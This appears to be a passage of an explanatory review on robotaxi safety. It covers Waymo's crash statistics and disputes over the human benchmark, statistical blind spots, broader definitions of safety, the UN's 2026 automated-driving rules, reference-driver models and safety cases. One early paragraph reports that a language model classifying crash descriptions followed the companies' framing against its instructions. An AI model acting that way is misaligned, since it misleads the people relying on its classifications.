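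Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. This comparison can't show how often the cars crash, but it covers every company that files reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, as did single-vehicle crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while the two numbers were equal for human drivers.

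Jang also found that the way companies describe crashes in their reports can distort how those crashes are classified. A language model read the descriptions and sorted the crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. It followed the companies' framing even though its instructions were to use only the contact points. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues call reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

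### Disputes over the human benchmark

Self-driving car companies must report almost every minor crash, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of serious injury or airbag crashes for underreporting.

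Some critics set the benchmark crash rate too low by counting crashes instead of vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet counts only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. Nationally, there were 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles in 2022, and 1.9 crashes.

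Differences in road type are harder to adjust for. Waymo weights the human crash rate by the parts of each city where its cars drive most and excludes freeways, but this does not fully match the streets within each area. Jacobs reports that in the IIHS data, half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars are routed more often along slow streets, part of the reduction in crashes comes from the choice of route. Passengers benefit from that too, but the same cars might have a smaller advantage on faster roads. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day because it has no data on when human drivers cover their miles.

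Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that those drivers are on the road too, so comparing its cars with all drivers measures the effect of replacing them. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but nobody can calculate such drivers' actual crash rate, because no one records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's figure, their rate of injury crashes would have to be less than a fifth of the average driver's.

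Empty cars also lower the injury count. Jang found that 52% of crashed driverless cars had no passenger. Among the police-reportable crashes Jang compared, 28% of those with driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap between 28% and 66%. Jang warns that trips with passengers may differ in route and time from trips without them. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbags in its cars deployed 95% less often than the benchmark.

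These corrections would probably shrink Waymo's advantage, but none comes close to removing it. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people much less often per mile than human drivers have on surface streets in the cities it serves.

### How a shift changes the average

That evidence describes the conditions of the past few years. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 100 per million in unusual ones (all figures invented). If *p* is the share of unusual miles, its average is

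$$\lambda(p)=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot 100$$

The table compares this with a human rate of 3.

| Share of unusual miles | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.099 | 63% lower |
| 1% | 1.99 | 34% lower |
| 2% | 2.98 | About the same |
| 5% | 5.95 | 98% higher |

The software is the same in every row. The share could rise if the company expands to a foggier city or a new kind of vehicle becomes common.

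Human drivers also do worse in unusual conditions, so a fair comparison would raise their crash rate as well. If they had 10 crashes per million unusual miles, and such miles made up 2% of their driving, their average would be 3.14 crashes per million miles, which hardly changes the result. The comparison depends on whether the car's performance deteriorates much more than people's does.

The company's own record would give little warning of the higher crash rate in unusual conditions. If those conditions make up 0.1% of 50 million miles, the car has about 50 crashes in ordinary conditions and 5 in unusual ones. An analyst who has not sorted the miles by condition sees only 55 crashes and an excellent average. Sorting them reveals that the rate in unusual conditions is high, but five crashes are too few to estimate it precisely, since they are compatible with anything from about 32 to 233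 crashes per million miles. The record provides no estimate for conditions the fleet has never met.

Insurers have a method for moving into new territory, which they call credibility weighting. They estimate the new claim rate as

$$\hat\lambda=Z\lambda_{new}+(1-Z)\lambda_{old}$$

where *Z* grows from 0 towards 1 as miles accumulate in the new place. If a fleet had 1 claim per million miles elsewhere and 3 per million in its first months in a new city, a weight of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.5. The estimate adapts to a shift, but only after the claims have come in.

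Some data suggest that automated cars perform poorly in certain conditions. Jang reports that Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assistance vehicles with about 35,000 involving human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but at dawn or dusk their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles. Because the data include both driverless cars and cars supervised by a person, that figure may not apply to robotaxis.

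Waymo's figures exclude freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The 95% that reporters quote beside news of California's freeway ban therefore comes from other roads.

### What a good average can hide

An average can improve while harm moves from one group to another. Waymo's breakdown suggests this has not happened to pedestrians or cyclists as groups, since both have far fewer injury crashes with its cars. The breakdown does not show whether children or the residents of a particular district have benefited equally. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with many emergency calls.

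Dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone does not affect an injury rate. Waymo's cars could pass every stopped school bus, and the figures in the tables would stay the same until a car hit a child. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two vehicles behind it collide, that crash does not count. Waymo has a sound reason for this, since police data do not list untouched vehicles either, but a car that often stops in odd places could cause more such crashes than a human driver.

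The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, but every car in a fleet may have the same fault. A fleet might drive 200 million miles a year with a hidden fault that a rare event triggers once every five years on average, causing 200 injury crashes in a day. The fault would add 0.2 injury crashes per million miles to the long-run rate. But there would be a 55% chance that three years of data contained no such day, in which case neither the average nor its confidence interval would reflect the fault.

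Software also changes while researchers are measuring it. Suppose a fleet drives 190 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, then 10 million miles on a new version with 1.2 per million. The overall average rises only to 0.63, although the rate has doubled. An analyst who looked at the new version separately would find about 12 crashes instead of the 6 expected at the old rate, enough to cause concern. Serious injuries occur about once per 100 million miles, so a doubling in their rate would go undetected for a long time.

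Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions when they study safety features, and that most of its data comes from recent miles because its fleet has grown so fast. It judges new software in a separate review before each release. That review did not stop the August 2025 release that made its cars drive past school buses.

### A broader definition of safety

Koopman and Widen think the industry's idea of safety is too narrow to cover such problems. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of physical harm combined with its severity. The standard deals with harm from malfunctions, so a car that does what its designers intended counts as safe by assumption. Robotaxi companies have preferred to advertise a positive risk balance, meaning their cars do less harm overall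 than human drivers.

Some of their examples are crashes that injured or killed people, but others would barely show up in an injury rate. Emergency crews in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way, and the count later rose to 74. A car that is unsure what to do may stop to avoid a crash, which is good for its crash record but can delay a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Nobody proved that these delays injured anyone. Groups of cars also became stranded, in one case because a concert had overloaded the phone network.

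NHTSA has not historically accepted a good overall safety record as an excuse for a specific dangerous behaviour. For example, it made one manufacturer recall cars that were programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen's definition of safety as a set of constraints would make this approach the general rule. Besides low overall risk, the constraints would cover negligent driving, obstruction of emergency crews and risk shifted onto vulnerable groups.

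Any large fleet will eventually break some constraint. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all the mistakes on their list, so under a strict reading no human population would be safe either. A workable constraint needs a tolerance, such as one illegal pass per so many thousand stopped buses. This tolerance is also a rate, but the rate of a specific behaviour reveals problems that an injury total does not.

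### The cost of waiting

Defenders of early deployment object that every extra requirement has a price in lives. If automated cars would drive *M* miles a year in place of human drivers, the deaths that one year's delay fails to prevent are

$$M(\lambda_{human}-\lambda_{car})$$

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove a tenth of those miles with 20% fewer deaths per mile, delaying them by a year would result in about 700 more deaths. Waymo cites a model by the research organisation RAND in which deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In March 2026 Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or about 45 a year.

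Others make the same case in terms of public health. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data up to mid-2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) presents his findings as a strong case for calling the cars a public health breakthrough. In the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state road-safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

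The argument is persuasive where the lower rate is well established, as it is for injuries on Waymo's present streets, but weaker where the rate is a guess. Suppose a new system could be either 20% safer than human drivers or 50% more dangerous. Deploying it widely at once reduces expected deaths only if the chance that it is safer exceeds 71%. Expanding gradually causes fewer deaths if the system turns out to be worse, and provides the driving data needed to determine whether it is safer.

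The benefit also depends on what people would otherwise have done. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce the number of such crashes. But Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than cars, so a passenger who switches from a bus to a robotaxi may face more risk.

A broader definition of safety can still allow some self-driving cars to operate before they meet every constraint. When Waymo stopped its freeway trips in November 2026, for example, it continued rides on surface streets as usual. The pause meant losing whatever benefit the cars would have brought on freeways, and no published crash rate measures that benefit.

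## What do regulators require in place of a complete specification?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a company's self-driving cars on the road before those cars have a crash record there. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The rules require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its car is safe enough, and to keep checking that argument once the car is in use, but they do not try to list what the car must do in every situation.

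### The UN rules of June 2026

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and draft UN Regulation No. 185 have the same technical foundation but different legal force. Under both, an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by a law firm, describe what manufacturers have to do:

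- Run a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development through to use on the road, and have it audited.
- Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
- Submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.
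- Monitor the cars in service and report serious events to the authorities.
- Fit each car with a recorder that stores safety-related data.

The rules for driving behaviour cover nominal, critical and failure situations. Nominal situations are ordinary driving within the operational design domain (ODD). The car must obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and events, react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

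In critical situations, where there is a danger of collision, the January draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, if a collision is unavoidable, the system aim to make it less severe. Uber's design in Tempe, which did not call for hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, would not have met that requirement.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to describe how the car responds in failure situations, when part of the system has stopped working. The car might use a fallback, a duplicate or differently designed system, or switch some functions off. If it cannot continue, it must reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a minimal risk condition.

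Sidley notes that the draft UN rules set no quantitative performance requirements. Their ban on causing a collision resembles the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which supplies formulas for deciding who caused a collision. The UN rules instead leave the manufacturer to justify its own interpretation.

According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an ADS may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This appears to exclude methods like that of Filos and colleagues, in which the car retrains while driving. The restriction keeps the evidence from testing relevant, because cars on the road run the same software that the manufacturer tested. But it also prevents a car from adapting to new conditions until the manufacturer updates its software.

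### Which rules are in force?

Regulation No. 185 remains a draft until the objection period ends in January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months. It would then enter into force on the date of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or given notice that they would not yet apply it.

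Regulation No. 185 is meant for places where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations, by contrast, as non-binding templates. The United States, China and Canada are among the parties to the treaty behind them. Each party is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

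### How good is a competent and careful driver?

A competent and careful driver is presumably safer than the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that its car meets the UN standard by comparing crash rates alone, and has to define a competent and careful driver in some other way.

The accompanying guidance lets manufacturers choose their method. A July 2026 revision, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers should explain how they apply this idea and allow for national differences. They may use a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance does not rank these approaches. Governments are due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

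UN Regulation No. 157, the existing rules for automated lane keeping, contains a well-known reference driver. One part of the model covers a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The driver notices once that vehicle has strayed 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 m/s². If the two vehicles' speeds differ by *v*, the driver avoids a collision when the gap at the moment of noticing is at least

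$$d=v(t_p+t_r)+\left(vt_b-\tfrac{1}{6}bt_b^2\right)+\frac{(v-\tfrac{1}{2}bt_b)^2}{2b}$$

Here $t_p$ is the time to judge the danger, $t_r$ the delay before braking, $t_b$ the time the braking takes to build up, and $b$ the full braking rate.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s when a vehicle cuts in ahead of it at 15 m/s. The reference driver would get 5.8 m closer before braking, another 2.5 m closer while the braking builds up and another 0.5 m closer after that, or 8.8 m in total. The automated car should therefore have avoided a collision if the gap was 10 m, but a collision does not count against it if the gap was 7 m, because the reference driver would also have crashed.

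A test like this is clear and repeatable, but its result depends on its assumptions. The braking figure assumes a road with excellent grip. If the road allowed only half as much braking, the required gap would rise from 8.8 m to about 10.5 m, and a collision from a gap of 10 m would become excusable. But a careful driver might have slowed down in the rain or left more room beforehand, which the model doesn't cover because it begins when the other vehicle strays.

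The model driver also never steers, and it does not brake early for a flashing indicator or a lane that is about to end. Regulation No. 157 applies the model when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, and when the vehicle ahead brakes. Robotaxis in a city would also need reference drivers for encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, school buses and officers directing traffic.

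A behaviour-based approach starts from what careful drivers do, such as slowing down where parked vehicles could hide a child. It can cover the period before an emergency, and developers can apply it to scenes that nobody has modelled. But it relies on the same vague words that made traffic law hard to formalise, since somebody has to decide how much a careful driver slows down.

The choice of test can matter a lot, as it does for the collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school. The car did well in Waymo's comparison with a model driver travelling at the same speed, but it might fail if the test were whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past parked vehicles at drop-off time.

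### How a safety case deals with unknowns

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning and assumptions that connect the two. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover but does not prescribe a design or a passing score for driving. The table applies a safety case to stopped school buses, using invented figures.

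| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars illegally pass at most one stopped school bus in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Results from simulation, a test track and supervised driving |
| Assumption | No other rule makes a waiting car drive on while the bus's red lights are flashing |
| Performance indicator | Illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses, counted across the fleet |

Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim. Suppose a claim allows an average of five illegal passes in a month when the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses. If the cars make 12, the claim is in doubt, because a fleet that satisfied it would make 12 or more in only about one such month in 200. The company then has to find out which evidence or assumption was wrong, correct the cars and revise the argument.

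If Waymo's engineers had written down the assumption in the table, they could have checked it before releasing the update that made the cars pass school buses. But somebody would first have had to realise that the cars' safety depended on it. The indicator counts illegal passes whatever their cause, so it is useful even when nobody has recognised the assumption.

The European Commission studied measures that might reveal danger before anyone gets hurt, using human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The results are promising, but an automated car may react faster than a person, so a distance that is dangerous for a human driver may not be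 dangerous for the car. Neither measure would have detected a car driving smoothly past a school bus.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a component fault, sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to make known hazards safe, and to discover unknown ones through analysis, testing and monitoring, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but it is possible to estimate how often new kinds of event will turn up. If $n_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once among *N* recorded events, a standard estimate by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing is

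$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

If a fleet has recorded 5,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds have occurred only once, about 1% of the next unusual events should be of a new kind. A developer could include this figure in its safety case and track whether it falls. But the estimate does not measure how dangerous the new events will be, and it assumes that conditions stay the same, so a fleet that moves to a new city has to start collecting again.

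The UN monitoring rules will not cover some events of this kind. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition it needs. But in April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that they need not report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore go unreported if nothing hit it. Reports of such stops would help developers test the assumption that a stopped car is safe.

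A second phase of work, due to produce proposals by January 2029, is meant to fill gaps in the rules. British officials found that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. They also suggested considering new requirements for cars that do not get expected remote support, as happened to Waymo's cars when San Francisco lost power.

### Putting ethical choices in the safety case

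Two car designs can meet the same overall safety target while distributing risk very differently. Suppose each would cause ten serious injuries over the same distance, but one would injure five pedestrians and five passengers, and the other eight pedestrians and two passengers. A safety case that claims only "no more than ten serious injuries" would support both. The UN requirement to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision does not settle the choice either, since it does not rank the people involved. German law at least prohibits weighing them by personal characteristics.

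*A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2020) proposes making such ethical choices explicit in the safety case. For the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, the developer could state the weights on total risk, equality and the worst-off person, the maximum acceptable risk, and the reasons for each. The developer could also add a separate claim about pedestrians and an indicator to test it. An assessor could then challenge specific weights.

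This approach is more practical than trying to specify the right outcome of every crash, because it doesn't require everyone to agree on an ethical theory first. But developers have to notice when they are making an ethical choice. For example, a team that teaches a car to keep away from trucks may not realise that it has moved risk onto the drivers of small cars.

ISO 39003, a guidance standard published in 2023, describes ethical considerations for developers designing how a car makes decisions, but does not prescribe the decisions themselves. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it and still give pedestrians different levels of protection. A team could use the standard to look for choices it has overlooked, and the safety case is the natural place to record what it decides.

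### National rules

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The Scottish Law Commission explains that, before the Act, the law commissions compared this standard with two others: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The government opened a consultation on the principles in June 2026. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), discusses both the safety standard and the use of described behaviours, so Britain faces the same choice of method that arises in the UN guidance.

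As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A flexible safety case is hard to fit into that system, and Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace separate state rules with a clearer federal framework.

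NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. The planned chapters cover safety cases, work zones, emergency crews and remote assistance, and the agency is accepting comments until July 2027. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) also sought to extend its mandatory crash reporting for three years in a streamlined form.

California has more direct control because companies need its permission to operate. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the state restrict part of a company's driverless service instead of suspending all of it. A restriction on certain roads, such as the freeway ban in November, takes the cars out of conditions where they have done badly and lets them continue where the evidence is better. This works when a fault is confined to those conditions. If a freeway incident results from a general problem with recognising cones, it could also happen on city streets.

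China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation was based on the draft global rules but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detail makes it easier for an inspector to decide whether a car complies, but the extra requirements can cover only situations their drafters thought of.

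### Should developers argue their own case?

A manufacturer writes its own safety case, chooses most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also considers comparison with a competent and careful driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

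Waymo's experience in Austin is a reason to take the warning seriously. The company assured the school district that it had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses, and more violations followed. Nothing suggests it was dishonest, but people who have worked on a system for years are poorly placed to find the assumptions they all share.

The obvious alternative, a fixed set of tests that every car must pass, is objective but covers only the chosen scenes, and a developer who knows those scenes can train for them. The benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues showed that a good score on familiar scenes can be a poor predictor of performance on altered ones.

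Keeping the tests secret removes part of this problem. Suppose a car fails in 2% of the situations it could meet. If a regulator picks 100 of those situations at random and does not reveal them, the car passes them all about 13% of the time. With 300 situations, it passes them all only 0.2% of the time. If the developer knows the 100 situations in advance and corrects the car's response to each, the car will pass every time, even if it still fails in 2% of the others. Random tests still miss any situation that is not in the regulator's collection.

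Regulators can use both tests and safety cases. European Union rules already combine performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The UN rules also allow authorities to run their own tests to check a manufacturer's claims. A surprise test can expose a weak claim, and testers can use the safety case to find the assumptions it most depends on.

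How far developers' arguments can be trusted therefore depends mainly on who reviews them. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority examines the safety case before the car goes on sale. Consumer Reports' objection is stronger in the United States, where a company could write a safety case that nobody outside the company has to approve. Even a strong authority needs enough specialists to question a company that knows its own software far better than they do.

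Reviewing the safety case will also become harder if developers replace separate perception and planning programs with a single end-to-end AI model. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider such systems because it is difficult to see how they reach a decision, reproduce what they did or find the cause of an accident. An assessor can examine a braking formula and its assumptions line by line, but more of the safety case for an end-to-end model has to rest on how the car performed in tests and on the road.

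This makes data quality particularly important. Consumer Reports wants companies to report how far their cars drive and whether a car involved in an incident was outside its operational design domain (ODD) or using remote assistance. To assess a claim about school buses, a regulator would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to provide.
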